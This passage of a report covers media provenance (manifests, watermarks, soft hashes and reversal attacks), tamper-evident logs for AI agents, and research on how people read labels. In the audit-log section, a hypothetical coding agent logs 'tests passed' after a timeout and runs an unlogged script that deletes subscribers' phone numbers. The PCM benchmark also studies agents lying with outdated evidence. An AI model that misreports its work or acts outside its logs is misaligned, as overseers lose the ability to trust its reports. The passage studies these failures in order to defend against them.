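The study assumes that a company generated and signed the file online, in a secure data centre, and lists the results a validator might get after various attacks and errors. The manifest can match the file, fail to match it, or be absent. The watermark and the soft hash can each give five results, such as a match with a stored manifest, a missing database record or an unavailable detector. That makes 75 combinations in theory, of which the study lists 60.

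Twenty of the 60 give high confidence, and they reduce to two situations:

1. **The attached manifest is valid and its hash matches the file.** This accounts for 16 combinations. The other two checks make no difference.
2. **The watermark recovers a manifest whose hash matches the file.** This accounts for the other four, in which the attached manifest is missing or does not match.

The 60 are possible results of the same three checks, worked out in a table, so "20 out of 60" is not a success rate. The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* instead describes them as combinations of methods that the team tested. Young and colleagues expect that until credentials are more common, most files will contain nothing a validator can confirm.

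Both high-confidence situations require an exact hash match. If a platform deletes the manifest but leaves the rest of the file unchanged, the watermark can be used to recover the manifest with high confidence. If the platform also recompresses the picture, or someone takes a screenshot of it, the hash no longer matches and confidence is low. Companies add watermarks largely because they survive such changes, but under this standard a watermark that has survived them can't produce a high-confidence result.

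"High confidence" here means that the file and its record are unchanged since somebody signed them. Young and colleagues vouch for the truth of the record only when Microsoft generated and signed the file online. Their procedure would also miss the contradiction that Nemecek and colleagues created, because it treats a watermark check as unnecessary once the manifest validates. Young and colleagues say their table is not exhaustive, and it has no row for a matching manifest combined with a watermark that leads to a different manifest. An AI picture re-signed with a misleading manifest could produce that combination, and the validator would report high confidence if the certificate were trusted.

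### Soft hashes and offline cameras

An attacker can't strip a soft hash from a file, because the validator computes it from the content. But a soft hash still matches after small changes, and a small change can alter what a picture means. Attackers can also adjust pixels so that two different pictures get the same soft hash, or so that a copy that looks identical gets a different one. Young and colleagues suggest longer hashes computed at higher resolution, which take more computation and storage. They conclude that soft hashes can't provide high confidence, and soft hashes are likewise not sufficient by themselves under the code of practice.

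Soft hashes are still useful to investigators. If a forger copies a watermark from one picture to another, the watermark's identifier leads to the first picture's record, and the second picture's soft hash should not match that record. Investigators can also use a soft hash to find an earlier version of a picture and see what changed.

Ordinary offline cameras fall short because their owners control them. A data centre operator runs the signing software and has good reason to protect it, but the owner of a camera or personal computer may be the attacker. Hardware can stop the owner from copying out the signing key, but it protects much less against an unauthorised program that uses the key on the device. Young and colleagues recommend running the software that writes and signs the record inside protected hardware, and using certificates that show how secure the device is. They considered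 phones easier to secure because phones can detect tampering with the operating system, though Buchanan later forged a Pixel credential despite those protections.

The result is awkward for news photography because an AI picture from Microsoft's data centre can get a more reliable record than the Courier's photograph of a real dam. Young and colleagues still want validators to show valid credentials from offline devices, perhaps with a disclaimer when security is low, but they say user research should first establish whether such disclaimers help.

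### A true record that misleads

The report by Young and colleagues gives several examples of reversal attacks. In the most troubling one, the attacker uploads a real photograph to an AI editing tool and makes a trivial change. The tool correctly records that AI modified part of the picture.

Suppose someone does this to the Courier's photograph and erases a bird from the sky. The tool adds its own watermark, and a simple validator reads it and labels the picture "AI-generated or modified". Anyone who wants the town to ignore the water can then cite a genuine detection result.

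In this case nothing is forged and the credential and the watermark are both correct, so a properly designed comparison would find no contradiction. The mistake is to infer from "AI processed this file" that the scene never happened. OpenAI warns on its help page that a detected signal does not show whether its tools generated or edited the content, or to what extent. An invented flood and a real flood scene with a bird edited out could produce the same result.

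In a variant, the attacker leaves the real photograph untouched and uses an AI model to make a close imitation of it. A detector correctly identifies the imitation as synthetic, and the attacker uses that result to dispute the original. Young and colleagues consider a digital signature on the original the only trustworthy protection against this.

An attacker can also do the reverse by removing both marks from an AI picture, adding a claim that a camera captured it, and signing it with a stolen certificate. Even a validator that shows only high-confidence results may accept the picture unless somebody has reported the theft and the validator's trust list is up to date.

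A cruder attack changes the unsigned date stored in a photograph to make an old disaster look current, or the reverse. Validators that read only signed records will not display the false date. From January 2027, California law requires large platforms to look for provenance data in widely adopted formats. Young and colleagues worry that laws like this could expose the public to unsigned data.

### Showing the edit, the original or nothing

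Young and colleagues recommend that, in the case of the erased bird, validators show where the edit occurred and, when possible, a thumbnail of the original. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) describes how a manifest can use "regions of interest" to locate the parts AI modified. A viewer who sees a small marked patch of sky beside the original can tell that the edit doesn't matter. The viewer needs the thumbnail because a patch of the same size on the dam wall could hide a crack. Young and colleagues leave this judgment to the viewer because it is difficult in practice to separate touch-ups from edits that change the meaning.

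Both details depend on the manifest, so the attacker can remove them by taking a screenshot of the edited picture. The AI watermark may survive the screenshot, but nothing would show how small the edit was.

They also recommend that public validators consider displaying only high-confidence results, which would stop this version of the attack. The screenshot no longer matches any stored hash, so the validator would not display the watermark result. But the same rule would suppress the result for a screenshot of an entirely invented flood, where a warning would have been correct. The validator can't distinguish between the two screenshots from the watermark alone.

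Under the European code, by contrast, if the public may see a company's AI-generated images, the company must let the public check them for each kind of mark it uses. The results must show whether they come from metadata or a watermark. Companies may restrict watermark detection for plain text because it is less reliable. Showing where AI changed a picture is optional, and the code encourages companies to consider giving detailed results only to some users, to avoid confusing the public. A reader could therefore learn that the Courier's photograph has an AI watermark without learning that the only edit was removing a bird.

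Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks deceiving the public would become significantly harder if the whole industry adopted Microsoft's framework, though skilled attackers could still get around it. According to The Decoder, Microsoft has made no binding commitment to follow the recommendations.

Current platforms are far from this design. In February 2026, Young and colleagues shared an AI image with a Content Credential on several platforms. LinkedIn displayed the credential icon automatically. In their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, an AI label appeared after the uploader chose to declare the image as AI.

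## Audit logs of what AI systems did

Many records of what AI agents did are self-reports, like an "AI-made" label that a platform puts on a picture because the uploader ticked a box. The agent's software writes an entry such as "tests passed", and the operator stores it in a log. Cryptographic methods can stop anyone from secretly changing that entry later, but they don't show whether it was true when the software wrote it.

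Suppose the Courier uses a coding agent to maintain the flood warnings page on its website, and the page fails during a storm. The newspaper, its insurer and the company that runs the agent all want to know what the agent did to the page the week before. The company keeps the log of the agent's actions, and it would benefit if the log showed that the agent didn't cause the failure.

### Building a tamper-evident log

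The simplest design is the hash chain, the log introduced earlier in which each entry includes the previous entry's hash. If H is a hash function and x_j is entry number j, the chain value is

Y_j = H(Y_{j−1}, x_j).

Someone who controls an entire hash-chained log can alter an entry and then recompute every later hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes such a log for decisions about agents' tool calls, acknowledges that this rewrite can be detected only by comparing the log with a copy of the latest hash stored elsewhere.

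Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, protect old entries with a key that keeps changing. The logging machine starts with a secret key A_0, which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry, it does the following:

1. It computes the chain value Y_j.
2. It uses the current key A_j to compute a tag on Y_j, which nobody can produce without that key.
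3. It replaces A_j with a hash of A_j and erases the old key.

Nobody can run the hash backwards, so an intruder who takes over the machine after entry 500 cannot forge tags for the first 500 entries. The trusted machine could forge them, because it has A_0 and can recompute every key. The intruder can delete old entries but can't replace them, and the trusted machine will detect the gap when it next receives the log. Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can protect entries written after the break-in, and that preventing deletion takes hardware such as write-once disks or a paper printout.

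This design assumes that the machine records events correctly until somebody breaks in, but the company that runs the Courier's agent might itself want to edit the log. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) therefore treats the logger as untrusted. After each event, the logger signs and publishes a short commitment to the entire log so far, and auditors require it to prove that the commitments are consistent with one another. With a hash chain, proving that one event is in a log of 80 million might take 800 MB of data. The paper's prototype needs 3 KB because it uses a form of Merkle tree, the structure C2PA uses for video.

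Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record website certificates, uses essentially the same tree. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, define it and give an example with seven entries. Let h0 to h6 be the hashes of entries 0 to 6. The logger combines them in pairs:

- h01 = H(h0, h1), h23 = H(h2, h3) and h45 = H(h4, h5)
- h0123 = H(h01, h23) and h456 = H(h45, h6)
- root = H(h0123, h456)

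(The full definition adds one prefix to entries and another to combined hashes, so nobody can pass off one as the other.) The logger then signs the root together with the number of entries and the time. This signed statement is called the signed tree head.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the logger supplies an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes h2, h01 and h456. The checker hashes entry 3 to get h3, combines it with h2 to get h23, adds h01 to get h0123, adds h456 to get the root, and compares it with the signed root. Each additional hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

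A consistency proof shows that the logger has only added to the log. Suppose the Courier saved the tree head when the log had three entries and the root was H(h01, h2). The logger now supplies h01, h2, h3 and h456. The Courier rebuilds the old root from the first two values and the new root from all four. Since h01 and h2 go into both roots, the first three entries have not changed. For a log of a million entries, a consistency proof takes at most 21 hashes.

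### A false entry that verifies

Suppose the log of the agent's work on the flood page reads as follows.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| 0 | Received task: fix the flood-warning page |
| 1 | Read the page's code |
| 2 | Edited the code |
| 3 | Ran the tests: tests passed |
| 4 | Saved the change |
| 5 | Published the new version |
| 6 | Told the editor that the page was fixed and tested |

The test command timed out before running any tests. The agent's software received an error message, but the model wrote "tests passed", and the software copied those words into the log.

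The insurer's expert asks for an inclusion proof of entry 3 and receives h2, h01 and h456. The computed root matches the signed one. The expert also checks the log against the tree head that the Courier saved after the first three entries, and that proof passes too. The log works as designed. It guarantees that these words were in entry 3 when the company signed the tree head. In the notation of Lampson and colleagues, "the company's key says that the agent says that the tests passed." The insurer can conclude that the tests did pass only if it trusts the agent on that point.

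Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious client can put bad data in the log, and promise only that nobody can hide or change it afterwards. A better hash tree would not fix this, so the insurer needs a record from something other than the agent, such as the program that ran the test command.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on agents' records, distinguishes three kinds of evidence about agents: events that the software around the agent recorded directly, connections that a person or a model inferred afterwards, and the agent's declarations about itself. The survey considers declarations the weakest evidence. A model's written reasoning is also an incomplete record of what caused its output.

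### Evidence from someone other than the agent

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) applies the distinction to messages between agents. In PCM, short for proof-carrying messages, an agent attaches evidence to a claim such as "the tests passed" or "Alice approved this refund". The agent's tool calls go through a separate service, the signer, which holds the keys and keeps a Merkle log that the agent cannot edit. For important calls, another program, the executor, runs the tool and reports the result itself. The signer marks each result according to who reported it, and the agent can't change that mark through what it writes.

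The recipient checks the signature, the inclusion proofs and the records, and classifies each claim as proven, unproven or failed. If the flood-page agent attached only its own entry, its claim that "tests passed" would be unproven. If an executor had run the command and recorded the timeout as an error, the claim would fail.

Even an honest executor's record can support a false claim if the rules for reading it are too loose. The command `pytest || true` succeeds whether or not the tests pass, so PCM accepts only plain commands that start with a known test program. Agents also choose the names of their own calls. In an early draft, an agent could name a harmless file read "refund-81-approved", get a person to approve it, and present that approval as proof of an approved refund. PCM now requires linked records that show what the person decided. A benchmark later exposed a related fault, where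 a person's approval of a $5 refund supported a request for $50.

That benchmark contains 926 messages from real runs of the software, 712 of them lies. Ghosh set four targets in advance.

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Accept no lies | Accepted 10 of 712 |
| Prove at least 99% of honest claims that have independent evidence | Proved 76 of 78, or 97.4% |
| Leave every claim unproven if only the agent's own report supports it | 72 of 72 |
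| Two separately written verifiers always agree | 926 of 926 |

PCM missed the first two targets. All ten lies it accepted relied on outdated evidence. In five, a test suite passed, then failed after the code changed, and the agent cited the earlier pass. In the other five, the agent cited an old version of a file. Both honest claims that failed were about websites the agent had reached, but the sites returned "page not found" and the executor recorded this as an error. PCM rejected 626 of the other 702 lies and flagged the remaining 76 as unproven.

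A recipient that checks nothing accepts all 712 lies, and Ghosh's models of six existing protocols accept between 504 and 712. A combination of three of them accepts 365, because none of them ties a claim to records made by someone other than the sender. Ghosh built these models from the protocols' specifications rather than running their software, and chose the types of lies, so the exact gap between PCM and the other protocols is somewhat uncertain. The result for self-reports is easier to trust, since it follows directly from PCM's rules.

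A message with one claim is typically 4 to 6 KB and takes about a millisecond to check, though the sender may wait about a second for a signed tree head that covers the latest records. The larger drawback is that everyone has to trust the signer and the executors. Anyone who steals the signer's key can forge messages, approvals and records. Ghosh recommends running the signer under a different user account, on a different machine or under separate control from the agent.

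A proven "tests passed" also shows only that an executor ran this exact command and that it finished successfully. Some test programs succeed when an option tells them to run no tests, and an agent may have written the configuration file that decides which tests run. The recipient still has to decide which test commands to accept.

### Events that are not in the log

PCM accepts outdated evidence because the sender chooses which records to attach. An inclusion proof can show that a test run passed but can't rule out that a later run failed. Ghosh proposes that a future version require the sender to attach every record from the claimed event up to the moment of sending, linked by hashes so that the sender couldn't leave any out.

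That remedy works only for events that somebody recorded. Suppose the logging software did not cover scripts, and between entries 4 and 5 the Courier's agent ran a script that deleted the phone numbers of people who receive flood warnings by text. The seven entries would still have consecutive numbers and correct hashes, so an auditor would find no gap.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system for recording what AI agents do. For each action it logs, the system records details such as the proposed command, the rules that software checked, any human approval, and what ran. It guarantees only the integrity of events that reach the recorder. The paper explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal, so an intact log does not prove that every action was recorded.

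Wang and colleagues write that there is no agreed way to measure a log's completeness. The natural measure is the share of real events that appear in the log, but there is no record of the events it missed. They suggest running an agent in a controlled setting, where a reference recorder captures everything, and comparing the recorder's output with the log under test. This could show that a logging system tends to miss scripts, but not whether last week's log of the flood page is complete.

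Operators can reduce unlogged actions by routing every tool call through the recorder. *aiAuthZ* describes a design in which every decision to allow or refuse a tool call adds a log entry, and the agent's own software holds none of the keys. The agent can still act without leaving a trace if it finds another way to reach a tool, such as a password stored in a file.

Another party's records can reveal an omission. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) describes a company's agent that renews a cloud service. The cloud provider can see the request and its effect, but not what the employee asked for. The company can supply a log of the instruction, but the provider has to trust that the log is accurate. Li and Xia propose keeping each party's signed account separate and preserving any conflicts between them, and they warn that a valid signature does not prove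 that an account is true or complete. They have not built or tested their proposal. For the Courier, the text-message company's records might show the deletion that the agent's log omits.

### Two versions of the same log

A dishonest logger can also keep two versions of a log. The company could show its engineers one in which entry 3 is "tests timed out" and show the insurer another in which it is "tests passed". Each version has its own signed root, and all its inclusion and consistency proofs pass. Laurie and colleagues concede that a misbehaving Certificate Transparency log could do this, and that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

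The deception fails if the readers compare tree heads. Two different roots for the same number of entries, both signed by the company, prove that it showed different logs to different people. Crosby and Wallach suggest that clients and auditors pass tree heads among themselves, or that the logger publish them where everyone can see them. PCM allows for outside witnesses, who sign a new tree head only if it is consistent with all the earlier ones they have seen.

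Bindschaedler and colleagues publish to a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. Their software groups events into batches and builds a Merkle tree for each. If M_t is the root for batch t, the software computes

R_t = H(M_t, R_{t−1})

and publishes R_t, which is 32 bytes long. Because each value includes the previous one, an operator who removes a whole batch leaves a break.

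In tests on artificial workloads, the system added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. With batches of 100, publishing the values for 100,000 events cost $2.30. The system detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry and every duplicate history, with no false alarms. Any correct comparison of hashes should achieve this, so the result mainly confirms that the software works.

The protection holds only if the blockchain stays available and unchanged, the checkers' keys and equipment are safe, or somebody copied the log to another machine before the attack. An attacker who takes over the agent's machine can still rewrite whatever the software has not yet published. The blockchain holds only hashes, so the operator can lose or withhold the log entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage good enough for internal audits, and recommend a blockchain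 only when the parties have not agreed on a neutral record keeper.

Few earlier agent systems seem to have had even the simpler protection. Wang and colleagues found no description of tamper-evident or attested logs among the observability and provenance systems they reviewed, though they chose works by following citations from 15 starting points and may have missed some. The delay this protection adds is too small to justify leaving it out. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports that hash-chained recording takes 93 times as long as adding items to a plain list, but still handles about 44,600 events per second on one processor core, or about 22 microseconds per event. A single step by an AI model usually takes at least tens of milliseconds.

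### Logs that nobody reads

Crosby and Wallach point out that nobody can detect tampering in a log that nobody examines. They add that a log is not tamper-evident if whoever controls the logger knows that a particular entry will go unchecked, because they can then alter that entry without detection. Their design therefore needs some auditor to check every commitment, and at least one auditor to be incorruptible.

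Even an accurate log is useful only if someone reads it. Certificate Transparency lets a website's owner watch the logs for certificates issued to impostors, but it cannot stop an issuer from issuing them. In the TanStack attack, the attestations on the malicious packages protected nobody until an outside researcher reported the problem.

Agents' logs are harder to read because an agent can take thousands of actions in a single task. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how well investigators could find relevant events in such logs. Only 1.3% of the results of an ordinary text search were relevant when the target was actions blocked by a safety rule, and 7.7% when it was one agent delegating work to another. Searches of the researchers' structured records returned only relevant events. The logs were artificial, and the researchers designed the structure with such questions in mind, but the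 difference is large enough to matter in a real investigation.

Someone who reads an audit log long after the events may find only part of the record. In the system from *aiAuthZ*, the operator permanently erases the detailed content of entries after a set period to protect personal data. The outcome of each decision remains, and the hashes still verify.

### What the EU requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. These include systems used in hiring and policing, and safety components of certain regulated products. The requirement starts on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for the regulated products in Annex I, according to *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Courier's coding agent would probably not count as high-risk.

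The law, reproduced in Mishcon's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, only requires that a system be able to record events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations where it may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring it after it goes on sale, and monitoring its operation by the organisation that uses it. *Record-keeping*, a guide to the Act, says that the law gives no specific guidance on which data to record and that developers should decide from their risk assessment. A developer who fails to foresee a risk may therefore leave out the events that would reveal it.

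The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.12* lists the required records: the period of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The list sets only minimum contents and includes no test of whether the log covers every search. Article 12 also doesn't mention hash chains, signatures or any other protection against later edits.

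Organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs for at least six months, according to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*. An investigator who learns of a problem after that may find that the logs have been deleted, even if everyone complied.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual technical logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply when people and AI systems work together on high-risk tasks. Many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible or whether anyone exercised oversight, which these logs do not capture. Regulators and courts may not share the paper's interpretation of the law. Whatever the law requires, a log can list every tool call in a hiring decision without showing whether the manager who clicked "approve" had read the application.

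## How people read labels, badges and missing labels

Most people who rely on these checks see only a small symbol or a few words on a screen, not the underlying hash or log entry, and have to guess what it means. The best-known example is the padlock that web browsers used to display beside a site's address.

### The browser padlock

The padlock meant the browser had an encrypted connection to the site, so nobody in between could read or change the data. It wasn't evidence that the site's owner was honest, since a fraudster can encrypt a connection too.

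In *It builds trust with the customers* (2022), Google researchers von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark surveyed 1,880 Chrome users in the United States, showing them the padlock and asking them to tick every meaning they thought it had. 74% ticked "the website is secure", 70% ticked that the connection was secure, and 51% ticked that it was safe to enter data. Only 11% ticked the secure connection alone, while 59% ticked it along with other meanings. Carroll reports in *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?* that only 5% of adults in Britain understand the symbol.

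The 11% figure comes from a strict test. Some people who ticked the vague statement "The website is secure" may have meant only that the connection was secure. That ambiguity doesn't explain the 30% who expected other protections, such as protection from phishing, but not an encrypted connection.

Earlier in the survey, participants saw the same mock online shop with a padlock, a neutral icon or no icon in the address bar. With the padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 53% with the neutral icon and 50% with no icon. Among people who saw no icon and mentioned that the padlock was missing, only 17% would have continued. They took the missing padlock as a sign of danger, much as someone might distrust a photograph because it has no Content Credential.

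People may pay more attention to a padlock in a survey than they do when shopping. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Schechter and colleagues in which every participant entered a password and completed a simulated banking task although the padlock was missing. They also cite Ma and colleagues, who found that more people clicked on phishing links or entered passwords on phishing sites when the browser showed signs of encryption.

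Google replaced Chrome's padlock with a settings symbol in September 2023. Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) gives the reasons. Encryption had become normal. Only 14% of the million most popular sites supported it in 2013, but by 2023 Chrome on Windows loaded over 95% of pages over encrypted connections. Users still mistook the padlock for a sign that a site was trustworthy, even after a redesign in 2016, and nearly all phishing sites displayed it. The FBI had already warned the public in 2019 not to trust a website "just because it has a lock icon" (quoted in iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*). Google chose the settings symbol because it doesn't imply that a site is trustworthy and looks more clickable. Chrome still shows the padlock next to the connection information in the menu that the new symbol opens, and still warns users about unencrypted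 sites.

Google could do this because encryption had become normal, so the browser could show nothing for encrypted sites and warn about the rest. But most photographs have no Content Credentials, and a warning on each of those would cast doubt on a huge number of authentic ones. Publishers who want to tell readers about a credential therefore need to badge the photographs that have one, and readers can misunderstand that badge as they did the padlock.

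### AI-made taken as false

People can mistakenly take "AI-made" to mean that media is false, a missing label to mean that it is real, or "verified" to mean that it is true. Most experiments have used AI labels, so there is much more evidence on the first two mistakes than on the third.

Researchers studying AI labels have to separate the origin of a picture from the truth of the claim beside it. For *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,354 people in the US and the EU. Each participant judged whether the claims in 24 social media posts were true. Half of the posts had human-made pictures and half had AI-generated ones, and within each half, six claims were true and six were false. One group saw no labels. A second saw "AI-Generated" on every AI picture. For the last group, the labeling was wrong on a third of the pictures.

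Participants treated the label as a sign of whether a claim was true, although in this design it carried no information about that. They rejected false claims with AI pictures 84.9% of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But participants in the groups with labels also rejected more of the true claims that came with AI pictures, and believed more of the false claims that came with human-made pictures.

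On balance, they became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The researchers measured this ability as

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of true claims a participant accepts, F is the share of false claims they accept, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who guesses scores 0. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For a person with no leaning towards either answer, that is the difference between getting about 59% and 58% right. The loss is tiny and only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), but participants expected a gain, and about three-quarters wanted such labels on real platforms.

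The experiment may exaggerate the harm. To get enough AI pictures with true claims, Höltervennhoff and colleagues had to rewrite the captions of false posts. If AI pictures accompany false claims more often than photographs do in real feeds, people who treat the label as a warning will be right more often there than in the survey.

Two papers with larger samples also found that labels reduce belief. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments in which 11,044 participants in total judged political news posts. Labels on AI-generated images made people less willing to believe and share the posts, even when the claims were true. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) gave a representative sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC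 page. Half of them saw a statement at the end that ChatGPT had generated the report. The statement lowered the article's rated accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and made readers less interested in the policy, but not less likely to support it.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), tested labels on 877 Instagram users in Germany. Participants saw 12 Instagram-style posts, six with real news photographs and six with pictures generated or altered with AI. They rated whether the event in each picture had taken place. An "AI-generated" label lowered the rating by 0.27 standard deviations, or about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A "Misleading" label lowered it by 0.28. The near-identical results suggest that participants treated "AI-generated" as a warning, although it is a neutral description.

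In that experiment, though, doubting a labelled picture was usually correct. The AI pictures came from fact checks by the German news agency DPA, and one showed the boxer Mike Tyson with a Palestinian flag that he never held. When AI generates a picture of an event, the label is good evidence that the picture doesn't document that event. Readers make a mistake when they also doubt a true claim that the picture merely illustrates, and only experiments that include true claims can detect this mistake.

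Other results conflict with these. In two online experiments with political images, reported in *It Works When It Works*, labels changed what people believed about an image's origin but not whether they thought it was true. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read arguments about public policies, which shifted their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Labels about the author had no significant effect on persuasion, judged accuracy or willingness to share, even though 94.6% of the participants who saw one believed it.

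A study in the *Journal of Science Communication* found that AI labels made false science posts more credible and correct ones less credible, according to The Debrief. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* attributes the increased credibility of false posts partly to a "machine heuristic", a tendency to think of machine output as objective and based on data.

| Experiment | Labelled material | What participants judged | Effect of an AI label |
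|---|---|---|---|
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | News posts with AI pictures | Is the claim true? | Less belief, in both true and false claims |
| *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* | Political news posts with AI pictures | Belief in the post | Less belief, even in true claims |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Instagram-style posts | Did the event take place? | Less belief |
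| Wang and colleagues | A news article | Is it accurate? | Slightly lower rating |
| *It Works When It Works* | Political images | Is it true? | None |
| *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* | Policy arguments | Is it accurate? | None that was significant |
| ScienceBlog, on the science posts | Science posts | Is it credible? | More belief in false posts, less in true ones |

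Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the material. A reader can judge a policy argument on its merits, whoever wrote it, but a picture of an event is weak evidence if nobody photographed the event. The labels were also worded differently. The label on the policy arguments attributed them to an "expert" AI model, which may have offset some of the distrust that a plain "generated by ChatGPT" would cause.

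The effect of a label may also depend on the items around it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which everyone read the same human-written Airbnb profiles. Telling people that AI had written a profile lowered trust only if they thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. An experiment with one labelled item could therefore give a different result from one with a mixed feed.

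None of this fully explains why two sets of experiments on political pictures disagree about truth. The effects may be small, and an experiment that finds "no effect" may have missed a difference such as the 2.8 percentage points for false claims with AI pictures. Public familiarity with AI is also changing. In a mid-2024 experiment, Wang and colleagues expected the label to be more damaging if they first told people about generative AI, but it was less damaging.

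Readers can also penalise a publisher when they believe a picture is AI-made, even if it has no label. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults a real article about protests in California. It came with either the original news agency photograph or a close AI imitation, each with or without a line stating its source. When participants were then offered the publisher's newsletter, between 36.5% and 39.3% of each group signed up, and the differences were not significant. But people who believed the picture was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up, even if they had seen the real photograph.

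Adena and colleagues conclude that belief about the picture drives behaviour. This is plausible, but they randomly assigned the pictures and source lines, not the beliefs. Someone who already distrusts a publisher may be more likely both to suspect its photographs and to refuse its newsletter. When the researchers looked only at differences in belief caused by the random assignment, they still found lower ratings of the publisher, but the estimate for newsletter sign-ups was too imprecise to show whether belief affected them.

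### Unlabelled taken as real

If some AI pictures have labels, people may assume that pictures without labels are real. Researchers call this increased belief in unlabelled content the "implied authenticity effect", after the "implied truth effect" that Pennycook and colleagues found with fact-checking labels on headlines.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested whether labels also change belief in unlabelled pictures. In the two groups with labels, only three of the six AI pictures had one, chosen at random for each participant. Seeing a label raised belief in the unlabelled pictures by 0.057 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.100). That is about 2 points out of 100, or one-fifth the size of the label's direct effect. In the first headline experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, this side effect was about a third the size of the direct effect.

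A small increase of this kind is reasonable if the labels are accurate, because a missing label, like a negative watermark result, is some evidence that a picture is not AI-made. Here a third of the nine unlabelled pictures were AI-made, compared with half of all 12 pictures.

The increase was 2.4 points for real photographs, where it did no harm, and 1.1 points for unlabelled AI pictures. Only the first figure was statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to show whether the two really differ. It is therefore good evidence that labels make people trust unlabelled pictures as a whole slightly more, but weak evidence that they make people trust unlabelled AI pictures more.

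This reduces the apparent conflict with *It Works When It Works*, which measured the effect on unlabelled AI images and found a total effect near zero. The German experiment also found no clear increase for images of this kind. The paper attributes its result to two offsetting effects: labels on some images imply that the others are authentic, but seeing labelled images also makes people more sceptical in general. The second effect is uncertain. In the British experiment, a label on one article did not make readers more worried about misinformation online, though one label is much weaker exposure than a feed with several.

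*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Altay and Gilardi, whose work Höltervennhoff and colleagues discuss, found no such effect for headlines. Perhaps people rely more on a missing label when they judge pictures than when they judge headlines, but nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

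How much the effect matters depends on how many AI pictures a platform labels. In the German experiment, a label lowered belief in a picture by 9.1 points, while belief in unlabelled pictures rose by 1.9 points. If those figures held at any level of coverage, labels would lower average belief in AI pictures whenever a platform labelled more than 1.9 / (9.1 + 1.9), or about 17%, of them. The figures probably change with coverage, though, and the average doesn't show the main danger, which is that the most harmful pictures may gain belief because people who want to deceive others will try to keep their pictures unlabelled. Pawelczyk and colleagues also warn against judging the side effect only by its size relative to the direct one.

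Complete and accurate labels would still leave people open to a different mistake. Höltervennhoff and colleagues labelled every AI picture correctly for one group, so a missing label proved that a picture was human-made. It didn't prove that the claim beside the picture was true, and half of those claims were false. Across the two groups with labels, participants believed false claims beside human-made pictures more often than people who saw no labels. They may have assumed that the platform had checked the unlabelled posts, or concentrated on AI and paid less attention to older forms of deception, such as a genuine photograph with a false caption. The Courier's photograph of the dam would be an example.

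Participants relied on labels even though they doubted them. In the group with only correct labels, 67.3% thought they had noticed unlabelled AI pictures and 48.9% thought they had seen human-made pictures with an AI label. The questions were leading, so these figures are probably too high. In the group where a third of the pictures had the wrong label status, participants still used labels to judge claims.

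The researchers also held five focus groups with 18 people. Participants liked the idea of labels, often for the sake of older relatives, but most did not think labels were a perfect answer to misinformation. Half the participants were more worried about unlabeled AI pictures than about mislabeled photographs. Few knew that a file could carry provenance metadata, and some were surprised at how easy it was to remove.

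A possible remedy for the implied truth effect is to add "verified" labels alongside the warnings. When Pennycook and colleagues did this, the effect disappeared, presumably because a missing label no longer looked like approval. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest a "human-made" label for pictures. People could misread that label too, since a human-made picture can still mislead.

### Verified taken as true

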